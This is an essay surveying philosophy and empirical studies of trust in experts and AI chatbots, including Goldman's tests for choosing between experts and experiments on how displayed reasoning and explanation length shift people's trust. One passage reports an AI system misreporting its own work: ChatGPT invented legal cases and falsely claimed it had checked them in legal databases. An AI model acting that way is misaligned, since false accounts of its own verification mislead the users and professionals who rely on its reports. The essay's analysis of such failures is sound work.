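# Trusting AI as an expert and the loss of doubt about its answers

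## How people decide which human experts to trust

Epistemic trust is the readiness to believe a source without checking each claim. Patients trust doctors in this way, jurors trust forensic witnesses, and car owners trust mechanics. People now also trust chatbots, which answer questions on almost any subject in fluent prose. Once people trust an answer, they usually stop questioning it. This is sensible when the source is reliable and the question has one right answer, and less sensible otherwise.

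A chatbot runs on a language model, an AI system that developers train mostly by having it predict the next word in large amounts of text and adjusting it when it predicts badly. To answer a question, the model calculates how probable each possible next word is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Developers also train the model to give more useful and accurate answers, and many chatbots can search the web or work through a problem in writing before they reply.

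People who ask AI systems questions learned to trust by dealing with other people, and philosophers have studied trust between people for much longer than trust in AI.

### Believing what one cannot check

Much of the modern discussion goes back to *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985). Hardwig begins by listing things he believes without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding, and that his irregular heartbeat is a premature ventricular contraction, an extra beat that starts in the heart's lower chambers. He can imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. For some beliefs, such as that relativity physics is correct, he could probably never get the evidence, because he never mastered first-year calculus.

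Hardwig argues that it is rational for person B to believe a claim if B has good reasons to believe that person A has good reasons to believe it. In his view, B is rational even though B has not done the inquiry behind the claim and may be unable to do it, judge A's results, or even understand them. Otherwise, he points out, people would become less rational as their culture learned more, because more of their beliefs would rest on evidence that only someone else had.

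He concludes that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational, which many people resist. A patient who reads up on his heart and then makes his own diagnosis replaces a tested opinion with a crude one. He can ask other physicians which cardiologist is any good, but that only adds to the people he relies on. Even with a lesser cardiologist, he does better than he would alone.

Hardwig also claims, more oddly, that B's reasons are evidence only that A knows what he is talking about, not evidence for what A says. Almassi (2007) argues against this in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, and the objection looks right on the ordinary meaning of "evidence". If cardiologists usually get this diagnosis right, hearing it from one makes it more likely that the patient has the condition. Hardwig allows in a footnote that the dispute depends on what "evidence" means. His main point, that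 B's reasons depend on A's and the chain has to end with somebody who did the work, holds either way.

An expert is, roughly, someone who knows or understands far more about a field than most people. Hardwig believes the service-station attendant who tells him his oil is fine, but would not call the man an expert, because the answer does not rest on a long inquiry. A stricter definition is hard to write, and Grundmann tries several in *Experts*. A definition based on having many true beliefs could include a gullible person who believed everything, and one based on accuracy could include a sceptic who believed almost nothing and so was almost never wrong. Requiring understanding would exclude the Indian mathematician Ramanujan, who, according to Grundmann, grasped correct solutions without having proofs of them. Grundmann concludes that an expert has more evidence about the field than most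 people of the time, reasons from it more reliably than they do, and is therefore competent by an absolute standard. The last condition excludes the phrenologist Franz Gall, because nobody can competently judge personality from the shape of a skull.

An epistemic authority is a source that is much better placed than a given person to get a matter right and can help that person do so. Such a source need not be an expert, as one of Grundmann's examples shows. Max can't do advanced mathematics, but his close friend Andrew, a world-famous mathematician, immediately answers anything Max asks him. Max is not an expert, because he cannot reason from mathematical evidence himself. But he is an excellent person to ask for a neighbour who needs to know whether a theorem holds and has no such friend. Expertise depends on what someone can do in a field, but authority also depends on who is asking and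 whether the answer reaches them. An expert who can no longer speak or write after a stroke is therefore still an expert, but is not an authority because they cannot help anyone.

Grundmann uses the case of Max only to argue against rival definitions of expertise. His own notion of authority is more demanding, because under it laypeople must defer regardless of any other reasons they have. Philosophers call this view preemption.

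### Two cardiologists who disagree

Hardwig's formula is easier to apply to one expert than to two who contradict each other. Goldman (2001) takes up this problem in *Experts* and traces it to Plato, whose Socrates asks whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a pretender. In a later paper Hardwig had called the layperson's trust "blind", but Goldman thinks it need not be. Laypeople lack the experts' reasons but may have other reasons, available to them, for thinking that one of the two is better placed. Goldman lists five sources of such evidence and does not claim that the list is complete.

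A made-up case can illustrate all five. A patient's heart keeps skipping beats. One cardiologist, Adams, wants to thread a catheter into the heart and destroy the spot that misfires. Another, Brook, advises leaving it alone. The choice is hard because the patient, unlike a third cardiologist, has no useful opinion of their own to compare with the two answers.

A patient deciding which of two experts, Adams and Brook, to trust can listen to them argue. Most of what they say will be what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the patient cannot tell whether it is true, so he should not expect the arguments alone to settle the matter. But if Brook rebuts every point Adams raises, and Adams never manages to answer Brook, that is some indication that Brook knows more. Goldman counts quick, smooth replies as a further sign but warns against relying on them, because skilled debaters and well-coached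 witnesses also give them.

The patient can also ask whether other cardiologists agree with Adams, and here Goldman does some arithmetic. Let H be the claim that the procedure will help. Hearing Adams endorse H should multiply the patient's odds on H by this ratio:

P(Adams endorses H, if H is true) ÷ P(Adams endorses H, if H is false)

If a colleague then endorses H as well, the patient should multiply again, by a second ratio:

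P(colleague endorses H, if Adams does and H is true) ÷ P(colleague endorses H, if Adams does and H is false)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Adams endorses the procedure in 80% of the cases where it would help and 20% of those where it would not. Adams's endorsement is then four times as likely if the procedure would help, so a patient who began at even odds should now be 80% confident. If an equally accurate colleague independently endorses it too, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or about 94%. A colleague who always repeats what Adams says leaves the patient at 80%, and so would a hundred such colleagues. Someone who follows Adams only 40% of the time, whether or not Adams is right, also adds nothing.

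The patient therefore needs a colleague who might have caught Adams's mistake. She could have read the heart tracing independently, or checked Adams's reasons for flaws Adams had missed. Goldman doubts that laypeople can assume this kind of independence, since people in one field often learn from the same few sources. When specialists split fairly evenly, counting how many are on each side is little help, and a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and less dependent on each other.

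People can also consider appraisals of Adams and Brook themselves, including their degrees, their board certification, and the hospital that hired them. Goldman treats these as another form of agreement, because certifying bodies pass candidates who have mastered the methods and accept the facts that the certifiers consider basic. A certificate is therefore no more reliable than the certifiers' knowledge. He cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the mental health profession had plenty of credentials but much less scientifically demonstrable skill.

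The patient can also consider financial interests, which are among the easier things for him to find out. If Adams earns a fee for each procedure and Brook earns nothing by advising against it, the patient has a reason to lean towards Brook. Adams may not be lying, because a financial interest can bias a sincere opinion. Goldman cites a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the analyses sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A bias that a whole specialty shares is harder to deal with, because it also undermines the evidence from expert agreement and appraisals.

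Goldman thinks track record may be the best evidence of all. Laypeople can check some of an expert's past answers without being experts themselves, because a claim that only experts can judge now may be easy for anyone to check later. Ordinary people cannot now work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. Similarly, the patient cannot judge beforehand whether the procedure will work, but Adams's former patients know whether their own hearts got better. Repeated success of this kind is unlikely to be luck, because a doctor picks one treatment out of a very large number. Once laypeople have confirmed a few experts in this way, they have some reason to trust the people those experts train and recommend.

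Goldman calls his conclusion "a cause for neither elation nor gloom". Jurors cannot leave the courtroom to research expert witnesses, and few patients get to interview people their surgeon has operated on.

### Does it take an expert to use the tests?

A cardiologist's track record is also hard for a patient to judge because skipped heartbeats sometimes go away without treatment. The patient would need to know how people with similar hearts fare untreated, and answering that takes a cardiologist's expertise.

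Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, raises this kind of difficulty as a general objection to Goldman's tests. He agrees that they pick out the right features, but argues that laypeople lack the expertise to apply them well enough to settle a live dispute. In a debate, a well-prepared industry spokesman will usually outshine a scientist who has never practised debating. Agreement among experts counts only when it is independent enough, and Levy thinks that Goldman's successors underrate how hard this is to judge. Scientists properly rely on one another all the time. A biologist accepts evolutionary theory partly on trust and drops a line of research because her colleagues have dropped it. Only someone who knows the field can tell when this reliance is excessive.

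Levy draws several of his examples from the COVID pandemic. Opponents of the vaccines could point to Robert Malone, who had real credentials and called himself the inventor of mRNA technology. Economists accused epidemiologists of ignoring the indirect harms of lockdowns, and a layperson who wanted to compare track records would have found that people disagreed about how to score them. Levy notes that researchers still disagree about whether the 2008 recession raised or lowered mortality, even though deaths are among the easier things to count. Both sides of such disputes also accuse each other of having vested interests, and many honest scientists depend on grants for their salaries.

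Levy compares the layperson who adjudicates in this way to an epistemic trespasser, philosophers' term for an expert who judges a question outside their own field. A virologist, for example, is a poor judge of whether a lockdown does more good than harm. If her training does not help her with that question, a person with no training should expect to do no better.

The tests still have a more modest use. According to Levy, people use them to extend trust they already have. A patient trusts a doctor because he trusts the medical school that gave her a degree, and he trusts a finding because he trusts the journal that published it. Someone who starts by trusting a clinic of cranks follows the same process just as conscientiously, but ends up trusting worse sources. Checking more credentials would not help him, because he would check them against the institutions he already trusts. Levy concludes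 that there is little useful advice to give individuals. He would rather improve their surroundings, so that reliable sources are easier to find and the signs of expertise match actual expertise more closely.

The objection is strongest for the disputes Levy has in mind, which are long and public, and in which somebody has the means and motive to imitate expertise. He grants that a record of good repairs helps a person choose between two mechanics, and a patient choosing between Adams and Brook is often closer to that case than to the dispute over lockdowns. But new brake pads that work show only that the mechanic can fit them, not that the car needed them. This limit matters for the patient because Adams and Brook disagree about whether the procedure is needed.

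Grundmann's position is closer to Levy's than his more cheerful tone suggests. He gives skill in debate little weight and limits the use of track record to fields whose predictions laypeople can check. That leaves agreement among experts, which is circular for someone who does not yet know who the experts are. Grundmann avoids this circularity by letting laypeople presume that scientists are competent, because science selects its members by training, competition and criticism. Laypeople should drop the presumption when they learn that those standards have broken down. This is a sensible starting point, and it relies on trust in an institution, which is also where Levy said people start.

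### Trust after the choosing is over

Most of the time, people rely on experts they have already chosen. Once the patient has settled on Brook, he takes the pills she prescribes and thinks about something else. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen treats this as a form of trust in its own right. On his account, to trust something to do a job is "to have an attitude of not questioning" that it will. Trusting a source of information in some domain means not questioning the information it provides there.

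A person with this attitude tends to accept straight away that the thing will do its job, and to dismiss questions about whether to keep accepting it. Strong enough evidence can still change their mind, but evidence that would matter if they were weighing the question may have no effect, because they are not weighing it.

Nguyen's main example is a climbing rope. A beginner may fully believe what she has read, that modern ropes do not break in normal use, and still worry about the rope while climbing. She relies on it for her life but does not yet trust it. In one training method, climbers repeatedly jump off just above their last anchor until falling bores them. By the end, they no longer think about the rope and can attend to the climb. In a lower-stakes example, Nguyen goes to the appointments his phone's calendar shows and otherwise assumes he is free.

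A person can have this kind of trust in something and still have general doubts about it. Nguyen imagines a researcher, Esi, who studies how badly human memory performs and readily admits that hers does too. She still trusts her memory as long as she acts without hesitation on what she remembers about breakfast and her doctor's appointment.

Most philosophers of trust would deny that anyone can trust a rope. Since Annette Baier's work in the 1980s, they have distinguished trust from mere reliance, and they have usually held that only agents, such as people and perhaps organisations, can be trusted. A standard example is Immanuel Kant, whose daily walk was so punctual that his neighbours in Königsberg supposedly organised part of their day around it. They relied on him, but they would have had no complaint if he had stayed in bed, because he had promised them nothing. On these accounts, trust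 also requires a belief in the other person's goodwill, in their readiness to respond to being counted on, or in a commitment they have made. Because these philosophers treat betrayal as the sign of trust, they would say we merely rely on a rope, which cannot betray anyone.

Nguyen replies that people speak of being betrayed by their failing memory, or by the ground after an earthquake, and mean something stronger than disappointment. He thinks they feel this way because they had made the thing part of how they think and act. He does not want to replace the accounts that limit trust to agents, and treats the unquestioning attitude as a second form of trust beside the one they describe. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, doubts that the two accounts are so easily compatible, since they conflict over the same cases. If Kant's neighbours stopped checking whether he would appear,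 they would count as trusting him on Nguyen's account but not on Baier's.

Viehoff finds no decisive reason to prefer either concept. He reports a practical worry among those who reserve trust for agents, that talk of trusting AI encourages people to credit a machine with responsibility that belongs to the company behind it. He answers that this restriction also makes it harder to say that one distrusts a machine. Nguyen's concept is more useful for explaining how doubt ends, because it describes what happens to a person's questions and does not depend on what kind of thing the person trusts.

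People stop questioning mainly because attention is scarce. Someone who reopened every decision could not get through everyday tasks such as buying dinner. Nguyen and his wife keep a shared shopping list online, and whichever of them is in the shop buys what is on it, without asking who added an item or whether it was a mistake. People rely on memory in much the same way. A long chain of reasoning does not fit into one moment of thought, so they carry forward earlier conclusions after forgetting the evidence for them. Accepting an expert's word means doing this with a conclusion that somebody else reached, and Hardwig's patient could not manage without doing so.

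Trusting a source without question saves effort because people don't check what it tells them, but this is also dangerous because they believe its errors and act on them. The software that stores the shopping list could drop or add an item, and Nguyen would shop accordingly. He is more concerned about systems that do more of a person's thinking, such as a search engine that ranks what its users see. Its engineers can change how the ranking works, using parts from suppliers the users have never heard of, and people who stopped checking years ago will keep relying on it as before.

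## Whether an AI system can be an expert or an authority

People can stop questioning a rope, a calendar or a cardiologist, but most would call only the cardiologist an authority. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) does not count calculators, maps and clocks as authorities either. They have no expertise, judgement or responsibility, and people trust them because of their design and calibration. A chatbot is harder to classify. It is manufactured, like a calculator, but a patient can describe his skipped heartbeats to it in his own words and get advice. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, noted that deep learning systems share features with both scientific instruments and scientific experts. Deep learning, the technique behind language models, trains large networks of simple calculating units on data. Duede thinks scientists who rely on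 these systems do so on principles that are new to philosophy.

### The argument from knowledge

A short argument says that no language model can be an epistemic authority. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, takes it from the philosopher Rico Hauswald, who discusses it in order to reject it:

1. An epistemic authority knows or understands much more about a subject than the novices who consult it.
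2. Knowing and understanding require mental states such as belief.
3. Language models have no such states.
4. So language models are not epistemic authorities.

Someone who dislikes the conclusion could deny the third premise and say that models do have beliefs, and some philosophers are open to this. Hauswald (2025) instead rejects the first premise. He points to structural similarities between how a novice deals with an authority and how a user deals with a chatbot. According to Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, he also finds that people already defer to things that have no beliefs. He therefore wants to define authority by what a source does for the person consulting it. In the passage Mizrahi quotes, deferring to a model means treating its outputs as indicators that certain claims are true, strong enough for the user to adopt the attitude they suggest. The outputs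 qualify if they bear "a reliable relationship to the truth values of those propositions".

Goldman's arithmetic shows the appeal of this view. If a chatbot recommends the catheter procedure in 80% of the cases where it would help and 20% of those where it would not, as the cardiologist Adams does, its recommendation should raise a patient's confidence exactly as much as Adams's does. The calculation doesn't include whether the adviser believes the recommendation. An adviser's belief may still help the patient estimate the two percentages, because he knows roughly how sincere, trained people come to be right about hearts. He has to estimate a chatbot's percentages some other way, most obviously by testing it.

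Bell objects that Hauswald's definition is too broad. A tree's rings reliably indicate its age, so they would count as an authority on it, and authority would amount to nothing more than reliability. This is a good objection to the definition as Bell states it, but the definition seems fixable. An authority, in the sense used so far, must also be able to help a particular person. Tree rings help answer very few questions, and only for someone who can read them, whereas a chatbot accepts questions in ordinary language and can fit its answer to the person asking. Adding a requirement like this would exclude tree rings without again requiring an authority to have beliefs. The boundary would be vague, and a good medical search engine might fall on either side.

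### The comparison with human experts

Other philosophers reach a similar conclusion by analogy. A patient reasonably trusts a cardiologist whose reasoning she cannot follow, so perhaps users may trust an AI system whose computation they cannot follow. In *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, Boisseau (2026) disputes such arguments, particularly the idea that experts and AI systems are both "black boxes" that laypeople may trust blindly.

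Boisseau seems to be right about opacity. A patient's inability to follow a cardiologist's reasoning is an obstacle to trust, not a reason for it, and the patient needs something else, such as the cardiologist's record, to overcome it. Another cardiologist can follow the reasoning and might catch a mistake in it, but nobody can fully trace the computation in a large AI model, including the people who built it.

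Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, defend the analogy between AI and experts. They say it was meant to show only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that AI is an expert, and they argue that Boisseau's objections to it fail. Grundmann's example of Max, who is worth asking about mathematics only because of his friend Andrew, supports their distinction. But if opacity doesn't justify the trust, the analogy needs another premise that does. The natural one is that AI and experts are both usually right, and with that premise the comparison with experts adds little to the argument.

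Majszak and Sartori also hold that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. A chatbot has practical similarities to both, even if one doesn't call it an expert. Developers can test it as they would an instrument, by asking it ten thousand questions with known answers, which would be impractical with a cardiologist. A user can also ask it for its reasons and raise a complication, as he would with a doctor. The reasons it gives may not describe how it reached the answer, but he can sometimes check them separately.

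### Expertise and understanding

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that AI systems cannot be experts. They reject the claim that a sufficiently accurate system is an expert and an authority, and that people therefore have a duty to rely on its predictions. Drawing on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the intellectual abilities of the knower, they say expertise requires a relation to understanding that AI systems lack and abilities that these systems do not display.

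The strength of this argument depends on what "understanding" means. If understanding a piece of mathematics means being able to explain it, adapt its methods and solve new problems with them, then the question is about performance, and the answer has been changing quickly. In the comments on Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), Eric Steinhart wrote that AI systems were good at combining old ideas and grinding through lemmas but did not seem to produce many deep new insights. He allowed that a recently claimed proof of the cycle double cover theorem, a statement about networks, might mean they had reached a higher level if it was correct, which human reviewers were still checking. By December 2026 AI systems had proved several famous open problems, in some cases with proofs that a computer had checked line by line. An argument that AI cannot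 be expert because it cannot do original work in a field no longer holds for mathematics.

Understanding might instead require an inner grasp of the subject, or a mind that exercises its abilities for the sake of truth. If so, no proof a system produces could settle whether it understands. This reading makes it less useful to know who or what is an expert. Grundmann worried that requiring understanding would exclude Ramanujan, who had correct solutions without proofs. An AI system can now produce both the solution and the proof and still fail to meet this requirement, but a mathematician who needs the theorem would lose nothing by using it.

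The new proofs also show that the systems' usefulness can't always be explained by their passing on what people had already worked out. For well-known facts, a chatbot could be compared to Max, and the people who wrote its training text to Andrew. But when a system proves a theorem that nobody had proved before, there is no earlier proof for it to pass on.

Ferrario and colleagues are less strict about authority. According to IBME, the University of Zurich's institute for biomedical ethics, they conclude that AI systems, including language models, can hold weak authority in certain contexts. They also argue that a person who successfully makes an AI system part of their thinking forms a hybrid agent with it that can be both an expert and an authority. A cardiologist who knows where her scan-reading software tends to fail might form such an agent with it, though a patient who pastes his symptoms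 into an AI system and reads the reply probably would not.

There is a narrower version of this dispute in medicine. Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, adopt the view that doctors' authority comes from the scientific method behind their practice, and argue that medical AI uses a different method. So a system doesn't gain a doctor's authority just by diagnosing accurately. That seems correct, but the system may still have earned trust in some other way. Researchers can test its method too, and a patient needs them to test it on people like him.

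### Beliefs and truth

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue more broadly that language models do not form beliefs or models of the world, and that building larger ones will not help. A model draws each next word from a probability distribution, which they picture as a random walk over a graph whose points are words. Nothing in the walk separates a true continuation from a false one, since both are drawn from the same distribution. In their view, a correct answer occurs only when the probabilities happen to match the facts or when some external mechanism constrains them. They coin the term "Epistemia" for what happens when people rely on such systems and plausible wording replaces evaluation, so that users feel they know something without having done the work of judging it.

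A language model does sample its words from a probability distribution, but that is not enough to show that it never judges a matter and so deserves no trust. One could describe a doctor in the same way. Given everything she has said so far in a consultation, each possible next word has some probability, and her mistaken diagnoses come from the same distribution as her correct ones. This description leaves out what shaped the probabilities. A model trained only to imitate text will tend to repeat common errors. But developers can also reward it for answers that pass a check, such as a program that runs correctly, which makes correct answers more probable even though the model still samples words in the same way.

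Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that greater scale "sharpens likelihood, not validity". If that means scale cannot extend what models get right, the mathematical results are strong evidence against it. A proof of an open problem is a long text that was not in the training data, and one wrong step can invalidate it. Some of their other evidence depends on the systems available when they wrote. For instance, they say a model reading a transcript may take "say that again and see what happens" for a neutral remark. They concede that newer models recognise sarcasm and tone better, but call the gains fragile. Neither the proofs nor the sarcasm tests settle whether models have beliefs, which depends partly on what a belief is.

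The proofs also don't give people a general reason to believe chatbots. In a computer-checked proof, the author writes every step in a formal language, and a program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, regardless of who wrote it. A mathematician who relies on the proof therefore has to trust the checker, and trust that the formal statement expresses the theorem people cared about, but she doesn't have to trust the model. No such program exists for checking advice about whether to leave an irregular heartbeat untreated. A model's success in mathematics may raise the patient's estimate of what it can do elsewhere, but he can't learn from that success how often the model is right about cardiology.

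Mizrahi makes a related argument that if language models are "bullshit machines", they do not deserve epistemic respect. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for speech produced without concern for whether it is true, unlike lying, which requires keeping track of the truth. Hauswald replied in the *Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective* with "Why Shouldn't There be Reliable 'Bullshit Machines'?" The question is fair, because a thermometer has no concern for the truth either, and people rightly believe its readings. In people, indifference to truth is a warning sign because it usually goes with being wrong a lot. To apply that warning to a chatbot, Mizrahi needs the further claim that its answers are unreliable, which will be true of some systems and subjects but not others.

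### Nobody to hold to account

The accountability objection applies however good the answers are. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) develops it for research. As Hardwig pointed out, scientists constantly use results they could not check themselves. Most philosophers who study this reliance think it is acceptable because scientists trust one another in a demanding sense that involves responsibility. A biologist, for example, trusts her statistician not to be fraudulent or careless. Training and peer review provide safeguards for that trust, and scientists document their work so that others can examine it if a problem comes up later.

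As Koskinen reconstructs the common view, a scientist may rely on an instrument she doesn't understand if someone else understands it, takes responsibility for it and deserves trust. Many AI systems perform computations too fast and complex for anyone to grasp fully, so nobody meets the first condition. The system can't fill that person's role either, because it can't take responsibility for anything. Koskinen asks when scientists are justified in relying on such systems, rather than whether they feel trust towards them, which is closer to Nguyen's subject. She thinks that philosophers of science have no satisfactory answer yet.

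Koskinen's argument also raises a problem for the hybrid expert that Ferrario and colleagues propose. She considers whether a person and an AI system could form one extended agent, with the person taking responsibility for the whole. The person would then be responsible for a part whose workings they cannot see. A cardiologist can learn from experience where her software fails, which is valuable, but knowing the software's track record falls short of the understanding that the older view required.

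Sparrow and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that if machines cannot bear responsibility for what they do, they cannot answer for the worth of their outputs either. On this view, a machine's "assertions" can therefore justify a belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. Mizrahi likewise argues that a source that cannot take responsibility for its outputs should not count as an authority.

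The tree-ring example supports Hauswald here. Nobody accepts responsibility for the rings, yet a forester who counts 80 of them is justified in believing that the tree is about 80 years old. She relies on the rings as evidence, not on anyone's word. A user can treat a chatbot's output in the same way if he has some idea how often such outputs are right. Sparrow and colleagues may be right that a chatbot cannot give its word, but that doesn't mean nobody can have good reason to believe its output.

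Accountability also matters for truth, though less directly. A doctor who could lose her licence has a reason to be careful, and a patient who knows this has some reason to expect care. Testing an AI system can replace part of that assurance, but it cannot provide someone to explain an error afterwards or compensate the person it harmed. Improving the system's accuracy would reduce how often such a person is needed but would not provide one.

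People can address this part of the problem, because a company or a hospital can accept responsibility for a system that can't accept it itself, but often they haven't. *How should AI knowledge be governed?* (2026) discusses AI systems that assess students. Schools and universities have arrangements that give human examiners their authority and hold them to account. An AI system that does the same job hasn't been through any of these arrangements, but it gains authority in practice simply because people use it and let it shape their judgements.

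### Whether to believe the answer

For a user with a question, much of this dispute is about a label. Bell suspects that philosophers created the category "epistemic authority" for their own purposes, and that there may be no fact about what it covers. He doubts that redefining it helps anyone choose between two AI systems that disagree. Calling both systems authorities does not show that a method for choosing between two cardiologists will also work for choosing between them.

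Bell proposes that philosophers reason about an AI system as if it were a human source, while remembering that it is not one. He borrows the conditions for this reasoning from the philosopher of science Mary Hesse. The system and the human source must share observable features, those features must be what makes the conclusion true in the human case, and there must be no known difference that would break the connection. For example, a doctor's track record counts in her favour because it bears on whether she will be right next time, and a chatbot can have a track record too. That inference does not depend on whether the doctor sincerely believes her diagnosis, so the chatbot's lack of belief should not rule out the same inference about the chatbot.

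Some patients take comfort in knowing that their doctor would feel terrible about a mistake, and they may be right to, because a person who would feel terrible tends to double-check. A chatbot's apologetic or caring tone is not a reason for similar comfort unless somebody has shown that its answers are more accurate when it uses that tone.

The patient with the skipped heartbeats can therefore decide what to believe without settling most of the philosophy. Hauswald would let him adopt the chatbot's answer if it is reliable enough on questions like his, and someone who denies that the chatbot is an authority could still let him count its answer as evidence. Either way, he needs to know how often the chatbot is right about cases like his, which he probably can't find out by himself. The dispute over accountability matters more when he decides what to do. If he skips the procedure on his doctor's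 careless advice, she is accountable, but if he skips it because of a chatbot, perhaps nobody is. That is a reason to ask the doctor about the chatbot's answer before he acts on it.

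## Signs of expertise that AI answers reproduce

A patient who can't find out how often a chatbot is right about heart problems has to judge it by what he can see. Goldman listed five sources of evidence about an expert: arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals such as credentials, the expert's interests, and track record. A chatbot user has some version of each, but it is usually weaker evidence than he would have about a cardiologist.

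Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, reaches a similar view from a different list of ways to judge a source. He believes a shop's website when it says that an item is out of stock, though he would not be shocked to learn it was wrong, and he asks whether he could trust a chatbot even that much without checking elsewhere. People judge claims they find online by asking whether the source is an established authority, whether it writes like someone who knows the field, and whether the claim is plausible. They also check the source against what they already know and compare it with other sources. Magnus argues that these methods all fail with chatbots, except that people still have good reason to disbelieve an absurd claim. He thinks this shows that the familiar methods don't tell people when to trust a chatbot, but not that trusting one is impossible.

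In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers who had cited court cases that ChatGPT invented. One of them had asked whether the cases were real, and ChatGPT replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, although it had no access to them. The lawyer took this reply as evidence that the cases had been checked. Many chatbots can now search such sources, but users who don't open the sources themselves can still make the same mistake.

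### Arguments on demand

A chatbot will give reasons for its answer, raise objections and reply to them for as long as the user likes. This looks like the debate between Adams and Brook, where the better replies were some sign of who knew more.

Quick, smooth replies suggest that an expert has already thought out answers to opposing points, though Goldman warned that coaching can produce them too. A chatbot's speed is even weaker evidence of this, since it depends mainly on the model and the computers running it. *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (DuVall, 2026), a master's thesis that applies Goldman's tests to chatbots, identifies the main difficulty as a model's ability to respond to almost any objection. A human expert with no good reply will often not offer one, so a reply from her is some evidence that she has a good one.

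By Goldman's ratio, a convincing reply may be only weak evidence that an answer is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot produces a convincing rebuttal 95% of the time when its original answer was right and 90% of the time when it was wrong. A patient who gave the answer a 50% chance of being right should raise that to only about 51% after hearing the rebuttal. If Brook could produce an equally convincing rebuttal 80% of the time when she was right and 20% of the time when she was wrong, hearing hers should raise his estimate from 50% to 80%.

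Expert style has the same weakness. Magnus points out that people who are fluent in the language of physics tend to know some physics, because they usually learn both together. A language model learns to produce text that resembles what experts write, so it can keep the style when the content is wrong. The style is still weak evidence of knowledge, because a model that writes well about cardiology has probably trained on a lot of cardiology. But it may write just as well about a rare heart condition that its training text barely covered, and a patient won't be able to tell the two cases apart.

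An argument can still help a user who can check its steps. If the chatbot tells a patient that a drug's leaflet warns against combining it with his other pills, he can read the leaflet. He then believes the warning because of the leaflet, whether or not the chatbot is an expert.

### Visible reasoning

Many chatbots show users some of the reasoning they write before answering, or a summary of it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that this display can make the system seem like a superior mind. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" sound like a person thinking, so users come to see the system as capable of judgement. Few people would let someone calculate their drug dose just because that person can think, but users also tend to assume that machines are precise and objective, and the combination makes the system seem worth obeying. The paper cites clinicians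 who saw an AI explanation that contradicted known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

This argument is conceptual, so the evidence for its psychological claims has to come from elsewhere. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) report an experiment with 752 people, which they preregistered by publishing their plan beforehand. Participants played hiring managers and earned a small payment for each correct decision. For the first 20 candidates, they and the AI both had ratings of education and experience. For the next 20, participants also had a rating of personality fit, which mattered more than either of the others, and the researchers told them the AI did not have it. For each candidate, participants decided alone and then again after seeing the AI's recommendation. Some saw only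 a message that the AI was thinking, while others watched its reasoning appear word by word.

When participants had the extra rating, their final decisions matched the AI's 77.3% of the time without visible reasoning and 81.7% with the longest version of the reasoning. A version about a third as long had nearly the same effect on agreement. The rating raised participants' accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without visible reasoning, but by only 15.0 points with the longest version. Participants therefore still used the rating, but reading the reasoning made them use it somewhat less, even though they knew what the AI was missing. During the first 20 rounds, visible reasoning also raised agreement slightly, from 88.7% to 90.7%, which was sensible because the AI was the better judge in those rounds.

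Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who had no such advantage. They gave high-school graduates eight problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an AI answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. Half the answers were wrong. Participants accepted 57.3% of the answers when they saw nothing else and 64.5% when they also saw the model's reasoning. The researchers conclude that the reasoning was "persuasive but not informative".

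Their own figures don't fit this conclusion well. Participants accepted more of the correct answers, up from 61% to 76%, and about 54% of the wrong answers in both conditions. Participants' overall accuracy also rose from 53.8% to 60.4%. With only 25 people in each condition, that improvement could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that the reasoning misled them. A separate argument that another model wrote afterwards to defend the answer looks somewhat worse, because participants who saw one accepted about 58% of the wrong answers.

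Visible reasoning can help a reader who can spot a flaw in it. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants who noticed an error in a model's displayed reasoning reported much less trust in the model. Those who missed the error trusted it about as much as people who had read sound reasoning. A patient reading a chatbot's reasoning about his heartbeat will often miss an error too, because only a cardiologist could fault most of the steps.

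### Length, warmth and moral advice

Length is an easy sign to study because researchers can vary it without changing the answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people questions with an answer and explanation from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. In one experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. In another, 179 people read explanations in one of three lengths, with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

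People also overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the ordinary explanations. However, the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of the selected questions right. Someone who knew that a model usually did better could have overestimated its accuracy on these questions without being misled by an explanation. The result about length does not have this problem because it comes from comparing explanations of different lengths.

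However, the wording of an answer can help people judge whether it is right. Steyvers and colleagues measured the probability a model assigned to its own answer, which gave some indication of whether the answer was correct. Ordinary explanations conveyed this probability badly. When the researchers matched the wording to it, so that explanations sounded unsure when the probability was low, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

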